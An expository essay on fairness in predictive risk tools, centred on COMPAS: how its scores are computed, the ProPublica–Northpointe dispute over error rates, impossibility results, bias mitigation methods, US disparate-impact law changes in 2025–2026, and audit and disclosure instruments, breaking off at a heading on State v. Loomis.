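# Fair, Accountable and Transparent Machine Learning, and the Case for Abolishing Predictive Tools

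## Predictive tools in high-stakes decisions and the research that grew around them

Predictive tools are computer systems that use records of past cases to estimate a future outcome for a person or a place. Courts consult them before detaining a defendant, welfare offices before opening an investigation, hospitals before offering treatment, and employers before hiring. The estimate is usually a risk score, which is a number or a label such as "high". These settings are high-stakes because a mistaken decision about someone's liberty, family, income, health or work is hard to undo. Since 2014, a research movement first known as FAT and now often as FATE (for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) has tried to make the tools fit for such decisions. Some of its critics argue that certain tools should not be used at all.

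### How COMPAS produces a score

Much of the argument has been about one product, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The American company Northpointe, now called Equivant, makes it and sells it to courts, jails and prison systems.

On 15 February 2013, Paul Zilly came before Judge James Babler in Barron County, Wisconsin, for stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer had agreed. But Babler had seen Zilly's COMPAS scores, which were high for future violent crime and medium for reoffending in general. He called the assessment "about as bad as it could be", rejected the plea deal and imposed two years in state prison. Zilly first heard of his score at that hearing, according to *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's 2016 investigation of the software. Babler later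 cut the prison term by six months, to 18 months, and said he would probably have given that sentence to begin with without COMPAS.

The COMPAS score starts with a 137-item questionnaire. It takes about an hour and requires an interview, according to the US Justice Department's tool profile, *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, from the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse. Some answers come from criminal records, and the defendant supplies the rest. The questions do not cover race. Examples printed by ProPublica include whether a parent ever went to jail, how many friends take illegal drugs, and whether the defendant agrees that "a hungry person has a right to steal".

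Each score uses only some of the 137 items. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) lists 25 items for the general recidivism (reoffending) scale and 28 for the violent recidivism scale. The general scale is a linear equation, in which the software multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret.

The sum means little by itself, so the software converts it into a score a judge can read by comparing it with the sums of a norm group, people whom officials have already assessed. In Northpointe's reference sample of 7,381 people, the sum ranged from −2.84 to 1.87. Northpointe ranks the norm group from lowest to highest sum and divides it into ten roughly equal parts, numbered 1 to 10. The defendant's score is the number of the part that contains their sum. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as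 high. With the cut-offs in the guide, a sum of 0.1 gives a 7 and a sum of 0.3 gives an 8, so a small difference in answers can move someone from medium to high.

A COMPAS score is therefore a rank. A person who scores 4 is rated less risky than 60% of the norm group and riskier than 30%, but the score alone does not give the percentage chance that they will reoffend. Northpointe warns in the guide that if the norm group for the violence scale consists of very violent people, a low score need not mean a low risk. The agency that buys the software chooses the norm group. Until January 2016, Wisconsin ranked its defendants against people from New York, Virginia, Wyoming, Michigan, Massachusetts and California. The state then switched to its own norm groups, the main one built from 76,776 Wisconsin assessments, as the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016) announced.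 The department expected no dramatic changes, but the same answers could now produce a different score.

Judges see COMPAS scores as a bar chart. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, a challenge to the use of COMPAS at sentencing, the state's supreme court described three bars, for pretrial, general and violent recidivism, each running from one to ten. Wisconsin's corrections staff had attached the chart to the presentence report, along with a caution that risk scores "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence". ProPublica found that defence lawyers usually receive the scores but rarely the calculation behind them. In Broward County, Florida, the judges who decide on release before trial receive the scores.

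Prison and probation staff also use these tools heavily. Wisconsin's staff completed 29,181 COMPAS assessments in the year to June 2025, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025). The resulting risk level guides how closely staff supervise a person, who gets priority for a programme, and how staff respond when someone breaks the rules of supervision.

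### The steps behind any predictive tool

Prediction in criminal justice is older than machine learning. *Abolish! Against the Use of Risk Assessment Algorithms at Sentencing* (Schwerzmann, 2021) traces statistical risk tools in American justice back to the 1960s. One of the better-known early tools, the Salient Factor Score, was used from 1973 until the 1990s and had seven factors. An assessor worked through a fixed list to arrive at a number (Council of State Governments Justice Center, 2013). Later tools added circumstances that can change, such as attitudes and drug use, partly so that staff could identify targets for treatment. COMPAS is a later tool of this kind, with far more questions.

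Builders follow the same steps whether a tool can be scored by hand on a card or needs a data centre. They first choose a target, the recorded outcome the tool will predict. The target stands in for what officials care about. Nobody has a record of every crime, for example, so builders use arrests or convictions instead. In a 2009 study of COMPAS, Northpointe counted arrests that were serious enough for fingerprinting and led to a charge and a court filing.

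Next they train the tool by searching past cases with known outcomes for the combination of facts that best separates people who had the outcome from people who did not. This step also involves human judgement. For a pretrial version of COMPAS, built in 2009 and 2010, the researchers used "subject matter knowledge" to pick 38 candidate variables from the full assessment, according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019). The factsheet also notes that the researchers, who gathered their data in Kent County, could miss felonies that unsupervised defendants committed elsewhere. The training data may therefore have counted some people who reoffended as successes.

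The finished tool then scores new people. To turn a score into a decision, someone has to set a threshold above which a person counts as risky. The tutorial *Predicting Crime* makes this point about COMPAS, which gives a number from 1 to 10, not a yes or no. The tutorial's tally of 7,214 Broward defendants also illustrates how much the norm group matters. If these defendants had resembled the norm group, about a tenth of them would have received each score. Instead, 1,440 (a fifth) scored 1, and only 383 (about one in twenty) scored 10.

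The last step is to detain the person, offer treatment or open a file. The equation does not determine which of these should follow a high score. Northpointe's founder Tim Brennan testified in Zilly's appeal that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing.

### Counting the errors

Researchers can later compare scores with outcomes. The figures in the table below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters followed those same 7,214 people in Broward's records for two years and treated any score above 4 as a prediction of rearrest.

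| | Score 1–4 | Score 5–10 |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest within two years | 2,681 | 1,282 |
| New arrest within two years | 1,216 | 2,035 |

The *base rate* is the share of the whole group for whom the outcome occurs. Here police rearrested 3,251 of 7,214 people, or 45%. The *false positive rate* is the share of people with no new arrest (the top row) whom the tool flagged. It flagged 1,282 of those 3,963 people, or 32%. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with a new arrest (the bottom row) who had low scores. That was 1,216 of 3,251 people, or 37%.

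Of the 3,317 flagged people in the right-hand column, 1,282, or 39%, had no new arrest. This percentage is easily confused with the false positive rate, which is a different measure.

All these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold. If a court acted only on scores of 8 and above, 1,914 people with scores of 5 to 7 would move from the right-hand column to the left. The court would wrongly flag fewer people but miss more of those whom police later rearrested. With the scores fixed, a court can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, and statistics can't determine how to weigh a needless detention against a missed crime.

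*Calibration* means that a score means the same thing in every group. Of the people a tool rates at 30% risk, about 30% should have the outcome, whatever their race or sex. COMPAS gives ranks, so the test is whether people with the same rank reoffend equally often in each group. Corbett-Davies et al. (2016) found that they roughly did in Broward. Among defendants who scored 7, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended. A tool can pass this test and still have a higher false positive rate for one group than for another, which was the subject of the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe.

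### The movement and its four words

The research community that took up such questions dates from a one-day workshop in Montreal on 12 December 2014, called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, or FAT/ML. Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised it at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. The workshop's announcement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, cites a White House report from that year which warned that decisions based on large data sets could discriminate unintentionally. The workshop raised technical questions about how to remove bias while keeping accuracy, how to define fairness formally, and how to test an existing system against a policy. These questions were new to the field. One participant, the blogger mathbabe (2014), recalled in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data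 models* that on starting to study them in 2011, mathbabe knew of nobody else doing so.

The workshop ran every year and grew into a conference, FAT*, which first met at New York University's law school in February 2018. The organisers expected more than 450 people and had accepted 17 papers, according to a press release from FAT* (2018). Google and Facebook Research were among the funders. One of the two prize-winning papers examined a tool that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen reports of child maltreatment.

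The conference took the name FAccT just after its January 2020 meeting in Barcelona. By then it had begun to include its critics. Shin (2020), in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, describes new tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, and a session on when not to design, build or deploy a system. The field has kept growing, and FAccT (2026) received a record 985 full submissions, up from 812 the year before.

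Jeannette Wing, writing as director of Columbia University's Data Science Institute, credits a Microsoft Research group in New York with adding the "E", for ethics, to fairness, accountability and transparency. The group's page, *FATE* (2017), lists Barocas as a member and describes work that draws on sociology, law and anthropology as well as computing.

Wing's definitions are a reasonable guide to the aim of each term. *Fairness* means that people use models to make unbiased decisions or predictions. *Accountability* means assigning responsibility for a machine's judgement, which can be hard. Wing cites the finding that Google showed advertisements for high-paying jobs more often to men than to women, which could be due to the advertiser, Google, users' clicking habits or some mixture of these. The movement's *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*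 adds that outsiders should be able to probe and review a system. *Transparency* means being open with the person affected about how a result came about. *Ethics* covers which data anyone should collect and for what purpose, and the moral choices that designers build into automated systems.

In Zilly's case, fairness would concern whether COMPAS made the same kinds of mistakes about him as about defendants of other backgrounds. Accountability would mean establishing whether the judge, the corrections department or Northpointe was responsible for a wrong score. Transparency would let his lawyer see the weights, and ethics would concern whether the form should include a question about a parent's time in jail.

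### Repair, refusal, abandonment and abolition

People who object to a predictive tool may want different remedies. *Repair* means changing the tool, or the rules for its use, so that it does less harm while it stays in service. Examples include changing what the tool predicts and adding a rule that keeps its scores away from sentencing judges.

*Refusal* means declining to take part. An engineer can refuse to build a tool, an agency can refuse to give it data, and a defendant can refuse to answer its questionnaire.

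*Abandonment* is an organisation's decision to stop developing or using a particular tool because of its harms. Wisconsin came close when it left COMPAS scores out of presentence reports, but this was a pause to await the ruling in the Loomis case.

*Abolition* means ending a whole class of tools on principle, along with the practice that makes them seem necessary. Schwerzmann, who takes the term from the Black radical tradition, holds that abolishing sentencing algorithms also means questioning the idea of justice as the management of risk. A county that replaced COMPAS with a competitor's product would have abandoned one tool without abolishing the class it belongs to.

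Advocates of fair tools hold that researchers can measure and reduce bias, and that a corrected tool may treat people better than unaided officials do. Advocates of audits, disclosure and appeal rely on outside scrutiny and on the right of the person scored to contest the result. Critics of both approaches object that these safeguards treat the circumstances of powerful groups and institutions as the normal case. Abolitionists conclude that some classes of tool should be eliminated, along with the practices they serve. Supporters of a presumption against predictive tools would allow a few, but only after whoever wants to deploy one has justified it. Others would keep the predictions but use them to reduce policing and imprisonment.

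## The case for making the tools fair

It is hard to show that a judge treats Black defendants more harshly. The judge may give reasons, but nobody can bring the same defendant before the same judge twice with one fact changed. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that human decision-making is so ambiguous that the legal system often struggles to establish whether anyone has discriminated. A formula is easier to test because a researcher can run it on thousands of past cases, compare its errors across groups, and run it again with one input changed. If the errors fall unevenly, the builder can change a weight, a threshold or the target, and the change applies to every later case.

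Research on police stops gives an idea of how much work it takes to measure bias in human decisions. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, studied 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. When the researchers adjusted for everything the officers had recorded, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 percentage points. But the records included reasons such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race and were poor predictors of a weapon. When the researchers adjusted only for the estimated chance that a person had a weapon, the gap came to about 15 points. Even this estimate relied on a form that officers had to complete after every stop, and on an allowance for error, because nobody knows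 what the people who went unfrisked were carrying. (Tests of risk scores run into the same problem when courts detain the people who score high.)

Advocates of repairing the tools also point to their accuracy. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) cites a large literature in which data-driven instruments tend to beat professional judgement, and concludes that negative headlines are no reason to give them up.

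### Four definitions of a fair tool

Builders who want to repair a tool need a definition of fairness they can check. In the formulas below, P means probability and the vertical bar means "given that". G is a person's group, a or b. Y is 1 if the predicted outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. S is the score, and F is 1 if the tool flags the person as high risk.

*Equal selection rates*, or demographic parity, means that the tool flags the same share of each group:

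P(F=1 | G=a) = P(F=1 | G=b)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity, the condition that a tool accept the same percentage of each group. A lender could meet this condition by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other at the same rate. The condition also rules out even a perfect prediction if the outcome is more common in one group.

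*Equal error rates*, or equalized odds, means that the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each the same in both groups:

P(F=1 | Y=0, G=a) = P(F=1 | Y=0, G=b)

P(F=0 | Y=1, G=a) = P(F=0 | Y=1, G=b)

A perfect tool passes this test. Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker version, *equal opportunity*, which covers only people with the good outcome. For example, among applicants who would repay a loan, the same share of each group should get one.

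*Calibration*, the requirement that a score mean the same thing in every group, becomes:

P(Y=1 | S=s, G=a) = P(Y=1 | S=s, G=b), for every score s

If the score is itself a probability, a stricter version requires both sides to equal s. A close relative, *predictive parity*, concerns only the people whom the tool flags:

P(Y=1 | F=1, G=a) = P(Y=1 | F=1, G=b)

Each side is the tool's *precision*, or positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome.

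*Individual fairness* compares people instead of groups. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 that similar people should receive similar treatment:

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are the data on two people, and d measures how different they are for the purpose at hand. M(x) is the set of probabilities of each possible decision for the first person, and D is the distance between two such sets. If two loan applicants are close under d, their chances of a loan must be close too. The hard part is choosing d. Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, point out that people who agree on equal treatment for similar cases may still disagree about what makes cases similar. For example, they may disagree about whether a first arrest in a heavily policed neighbourhood is comparable to a first arrest in a quiet one.

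Leaving race or sex out of the data doesn't achieve any of this. Other inputs often reveal a person's race or sex, as Hardt and colleagues note. Leaving them out can also make a score misleading. In Broward County, 61.2% of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women, according to ProPublica. Northpointe sells a separate test for women, which the county did not use.

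### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its reporters based this finding on error rates, which they calculated separately for Black and white defendants, again treating any score above 4 as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
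| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest (45%), compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants (23%). Among defendants whom police rearrested, white defendants were much more likely to have had a low score.

Northpointe's researchers rejected the analysis, replying that the proper test was predictive parity and that COMPAS passed it. ProPublica's own precision figures, 63% and 59%, are indeed close. The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp separately showed that COMPAS was well calibrated. Other critics said that ProPublica had set the threshold too low.

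Chouldechova found that large differences in error rates between Black and white defendants remained when the cut-off was 7 instead of 4, and also among defendants with few or no prior offences. After adjusting for age, sex, prior record and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a high-risk rating for a Black defendant who did not reoffend were still 1.72 times those for a comparable white defendant.

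*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica's reporters had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in their two-year sample. This inflated the base rates and the precision, but made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica based its accusation.

ProPublica and Northpointe grouped the same people differently. ProPublica counted how many people with no new arrest had high scores, while Northpointe counted how many people with high scores had a new arrest.

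### Why both sides could be right

A little algebra connects the two calculations. Suppose a share p of a group has the outcome (the base rate), and the tool misses a share FNR of these people (the false negative rate). The tool then correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group.

Precision fixes the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones at (1 − PPV)/PPV. At a precision of 60%, for example, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones. Multiplying the correct flags by this ratio gives the wrong flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people without the outcome, who make up 1 − p of the group. The result is Chouldechova's identity:

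FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same precision and false negative rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for those groups must differ. In the following example, each group has 1,000 people. For both groups, the tool has a precision of 60% and detects 60% of the people who will have the outcome.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who have the outcome | 500 | 200 |
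| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| People who do not have the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

Among people who will not have the outcome, members of group A are four times as likely to be flagged as members of group B. The tool applies the same standard to both groups, and the whole difference comes from p/(1 − p), which is 1 for group A and 1/4 for group B.

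If the false positive rate had to be 10% in both groups and precision stayed at 60%, the tool could flag only 125 people in group A, 75 of them correctly. It would miss 425 of the 500 people it was supposed to find. If the tool instead made errors in group B at group A's rates, it would flag 120 people in group B correctly and 320 wrongly. A flagged person would then have a 27% chance of the outcome in group B, compared with 60% in group A.

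Chouldechova did a similar calculation for Broward. If precision stayed equal between the groups, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate would raise their false negative rate from 28% to about 70%. At least in some cases, Chouldechova prefers to let precision differ slightly between groups, for instance by giving each its own cut-off. Even a small difference makes a wide range of error rates possible.

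The gap in false positive rates matters if a flag brings a heavier penalty. Suppose a court adds a year to the sentence of everyone flagged. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in added time between the groups is that year multiplied by the gap. At Broward's rates, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve, on average, about two and a half months more than their white counterparts.

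Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that needs no threshold. They considered scores that are probabilities and set three conditions: the scores must be calibrated within each group, the average score of people who have the outcome must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who do not.

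The core of the proof is short. Call the average score y for people with the outcome and x for people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and therefore x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Both groups share the same x and y. If their base rates differ, the equation can hold for both only when y is 1 and x is 0, meaning the tool predicts perfectly. A tool can therefore meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

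### What the incompatibility does not show

People sometimes describe these theorems as proof that fairness is impossible. Green and Hu say this confuses a statistical property with a social ideal, since the theorems rule out only a combination of particular statistics. They also object to the conclusion that all choices are then equally good. In their reading, there may still be right answers, though the theorems show that none are easy.

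The theorems also don't fix the size of the gap, so a vendor can't blame them for all of a large one. In the worked example, if precision and detection both rose from 60% to 90%, the false positive rates would fall to 10% and 2.5%. The ratio would still be four to one, but the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 7.5, and far fewer people in both groups would be wrongly flagged.

The identity also takes the base rates as given. For COMPAS these are rearrest rates, while courts care about reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of the people in the Broward data with no new arrest probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, both the measured base rates and error rates may be misleading.

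Finally, the theorems give no reason to prefer a judge to a formula. They hold regardless of how someone arrives at the estimates, and Kleinberg and colleagues say the same criticism applies to a system of human decision-makers.

### Whether choosing a metric is a political choice

If a tool cannot meet every definition of fairness, somebody has to choose among them. Green and Hu argue that this choice is political and that technical language hides this. A sentencing court has several aims, including deterrence, rehabilitation, just punishment and keeping dangerous people off the streets. Only the last has data suited to machine learning, namely rearrest records. A risk score can therefore push judges towards that aim, changing sentencing policy without a vote or a public debate. Comparing error rates between groups will not reveal this change, or show whether a tool makes too many mistakes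 about everyone.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, criticise the metrics on statistical grounds. They find serious faults in rules against using protected traits, rules that equalise error rates, and calibration. The figures for women in Broward show the problem with ignoring a protected trait. Error rates depend on who is in the group as well as on how the tool treats them. A county could lower a group's false positive rate by arresting more of its low-risk members, which would enlarge the denominator without treating anyone better. Calibration is too easy to satisfy. Where two groups have equal base rates, a tool that gives everyone the same score is perfectly calibrated but useless to a court.

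Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead estimate each person's risk as well as the data allow and treat people with similar risks alike, which in practice means using one threshold for everyone. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto illustrate the intuition with a court that must jail a fixed number of people and so should jail those most likely to reoffend. In a longer version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) show that policies designed to satisfy the common definitions of fairness are typically "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that the decision-maker could have chosen another policy that did better on all the goals in question.

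But a single threshold is a political choice too, because somebody has to decide where to put it and whether preventing rearrests is the right goal. Green and Hu are right about that, though it doesn't seem to count against repair in particular. A judge without a score also weighs needless detention against missed crime, usually without saying how much weight each gets. With a formula, a legislature can set those weights and voters can object to them. Green and Hu want democratic deliberation alongside technical analysis, which is compatible with repair. Their point about aims is harder to answer, because no adjustment to a tool can establish that its purpose is just.

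The inventors of the metrics claim less for them than critics sometimes suggest. Hardt and colleagues write that their test cannot prove a tool fair or unfair, and they illustrate this with two imaginary cases. In one, the best-predicting score relies on race or a stand-in for it. In the other, it relies only on a relevant fact such as wealth, which happens to differ by race. The scores, outcomes and group memberships follow the same statistical pattern in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires knowing what the inputs mean, which a test that uses only those three things cannot take into account.

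### Mitigation before, during and after training

Once the people responsible have chosen a definition of fairness, builders can act at three stages. Before training, they can change the data by collecting more cases from a group that the tool predicts badly, picking a better target, or transforming the inputs to carry as little information as possible about group membership. During training, they can add a penalty for disparity to the quantity being minimised, which balances accuracy against equal treatment. After training, they can change how scores are turned into decisions without changing the model.

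Hardt and colleagues worked out the last approach in detail. They illustrated it with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and a record of who fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. Their hypothetical lender makes money on borrowers who have more than an 82% chance of not falling that far behind.

To achieve equal opportunity, the lender calculates the share of reliable borrowers and the share of defaulters in each racial group who would get a loan at every possible cut-off. It then picks a target, such as lending to 80% of reliable borrowers, and finds the cut-off in each group that meets it. It works out the profit, repeats the exercise for other targets and keeps the most profitable one. The lender needs only each borrower's score, racial group and repayment record, so it does not have to retrain the model or know how it works.

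Equalized odds is more demanding, because the share of defaulters who get loans must also match across groups. One cut-off per group generally can't equalize both shares, so the lender sets two cut-offs for a group. It approves everyone above the upper one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves those in between at random with a fixed probability. These decisions can be no more accurate for any group than for the group whose behaviour the score predicts worst.

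Each rule reduced the lender's profit. A single cut-off for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and equal selection rates 69.8%. Hardt and colleagues regard the lost profit as an advantage because it shifts the burden of poor prediction from the badly predicted group to the lender, who can improve the predictions by gathering better data. But their method has an obvious legal weakness, because a lender who used it on real applicants would hold them to different cut-offs according to race.

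### Looking for an equally accurate, less discriminatory model

Builders can sometimes reduce disparity without losing accuracy or treating anyone differently by race. Suppose two models each make two mistakes about ten loan applicants. One wrongly rejects two women, and the other wrongly rejects a woman and a man. Both are 80% accurate, but the second approves more women. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that such alternatives nearly always exist, because there are many ways to distribute the same number of errors over a population. Computer scientists call the existence of different but equally accurate models *model multiplicity*.

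The search for a fairer model fits into ordinary development. Builders already try out different inputs, ways of filling in missing data and training settings, and keep the most accurate version. Black and colleagues propose that they also record the gap in selection rates between groups for each version, set a margin within which they regard models as equally accurate, and choose the version within that margin that has the smallest gap. They should then test that version on fresh data, in case the improvement was due to chance. Since the models used for credit and hiring are relatively simple, the search should take little extra computing.

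People can disagree about the margin. When an independent monitor found less discriminatory versions of a model belonging to the lender Upstart, the company declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would reduce accuracy too much. It is also unclear when a builder may stop searching, because the next attempt might always produce a better model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which a firm keeps training models only while the expected reduction in disparity is large enough to justify another attempt.

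Chouldechova's identity holds for all of these models, so model multiplicity does not remove the constraint. And when a model makes few mistakes, there are few to redistribute, so the gap between groups may barely change. Black and colleagues add that the existence of a better version does not justify using a fundamentally flawed tool, and that the best alternative may not be an algorithm.

### Disparate-impact law after 2025

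In American law, the search for alternatives is part of the doctrine of *disparate impact*, under which a practice can be illegal because of its effects even if nobody meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high-school diploma for promotion, which shut out most Black employees and had little to do with the work. The doctrine suits algorithms because few take race as an input. Jung and colleagues point out that a standard test for unequal treatment will correctly show that race had no direct effect on such a tool's decision, even if the tool harms one group without justification.

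The plaintiff must first show that a practice has a disparate impact. The defendant must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that meets the same need with less disparate impact. Black and colleagues would put more of the burden on the defendant, who has the data and the model. In their view, a company cannot call a model "necessary" if a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity.

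They made this proposal in 2024, when federal agencies were moving in the same direction. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes that various federal and state regulators had told firms to look for less discriminatory alternatives. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability, and agencies have since been dismantling their rules.

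Much of this has happened in 2026. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding its disparate impact regulation (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department followed in July and will now treat a school policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also abandoned disparate impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and in effect force companies to make decisions based on race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). For hospitals, the important change is a final rule from the health department that removes disparate impact from its enforcement of Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of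 federal money (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

Employment is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Agencies can withdraw their own regulations and decline to bring cases, but they can't repeal a statute. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), argues that these provisions still protect workers from unfair screening by AI. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) calls civil rights law one of the few existing tools for holding anyone to account when automated hiring systems violate workers' rights.

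The Justice Department wants to narrow the statute by interpretation. In a 9 June 2026 opinion, its Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. According to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), the office would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that a practice was rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. The plaintiff would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and produce an equally effective alternative. By October the EEOC had sent the White House, for review, a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

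The opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind the courts. Even if judges adopted it, model multiplicity could still help a plaintiff meet the last requirement, since Black and colleagues defined their alternatives as equally accurate. They also argue that searching for such alternatives does not amount to making decisions based on race, because a builder who compares the racial effects of two models is choosing a rule for everyone, and no applicant's result depends on that applicant's own race. For now, a rejected job applicant can still bring a disparate-impact claim over a screening tool under Title VII, but can expect little help from the federal government.

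## The case for audits, disclosure and the right to appeal

A rejected applicant can hardly bring a disparate-impact claim over a screening tool without knowing that the employer used one. Even if the applicant knows, the employer may be unable to explain the rejection, as Burrows warns. A second group of reformers considers this the main fault of predictive tools. In their view, vendors and officials use the tools to exercise power over people who cannot see how a score was produced or contest it, and equal error rates do not help someone whose file contains a mistake.

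The legal scholar Danielle Citron set out this view in *Technological Due Process* (2008), six years before the first FAT workshop. Her main example was Colorado's benefits system, where programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules into the software and in effect changed the law without a vote or a public hearing. Citron proposed procedural remedies. The software should record which rules it applied in each case, the agency should give people its reasons, and a hearing officer who relies on the computer's answer should have to explain why.

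People who disagree about whether to equalise precision or false positive rates may still agree that a defendant should see the evidence. A hearing can also catch an error in one person's file that no group statistic will show. But a hearing only helps if the person knows to ask for one and the reviewer has enough information and authority to change the result.

### How the instruments work and whom they bind

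Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards* in 2019. A model card is a short document, accompanying a trained model, in which the builders state which uses they intended and which they advise against, describe the test data, and break down the error rates by group. Timnit Gebru and colleagues had proposed *datasheets* in 2018, in which the creators of a data set explain why and how they collected it and who is missing from it. Buyers of the pretrial version of COMPAS could have learned about the gaps in its Kent County data from a datasheet. Builders write these documents themselves and decide what to include, unless a law or contract requires otherwise.

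Officials carry out an *impact assessment* before they put a tool into service. Under a 2019 Canadian directive, federal departments must answer a questionnaire about each automated decision system, including whom it affects and how easily its effects could be reversed. The answers determine the system's impact level, from I to IV, and departments have more duties at higher levels. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. The directive doesn't bind private companies or the provinces.

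In an *outside audit*, someone other than the builder tests the tool. ProPublica audited COMPAS using public records, but most auditors need the company's cooperation. With *black-box* access, they can only submit cases and look at the scores. With fuller access, they can also examine the weights and the training data. Auditors must also decide whether to test the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that New York City's audit rules leave this choice open.

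*Explanations* deal with a single decision. For a linear score like COMPAS, a clerk with the weights could list the inputs that added most to the score. For more complex models, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed *counterfactual explanations*, in which software looks for the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the result. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been €5,000 higher. The bank can do this without revealing the model, but the applicant doesn't learn whether income should have counted so much. In the United States, lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision.

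The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, bars organisations, with some exceptions, from making decisions with serious effects on people solely by automated means. Where an exception applies, the person can usually demand that a human review the case, and can contest the outcome. The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an organisation can have an employee sign off on every score. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, ruling that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on its score.

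Ethics codes and review boards are the weakest of these measures, since a company can usually ignore them. Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police, followed its ethics board's advice in 2019 and kept face recognition off its cameras. In 2022 it announced a plan for drones armed with Tasers, even though most of the board had voted against a trial. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the plan.

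### What the court allowed in State v. Loomis

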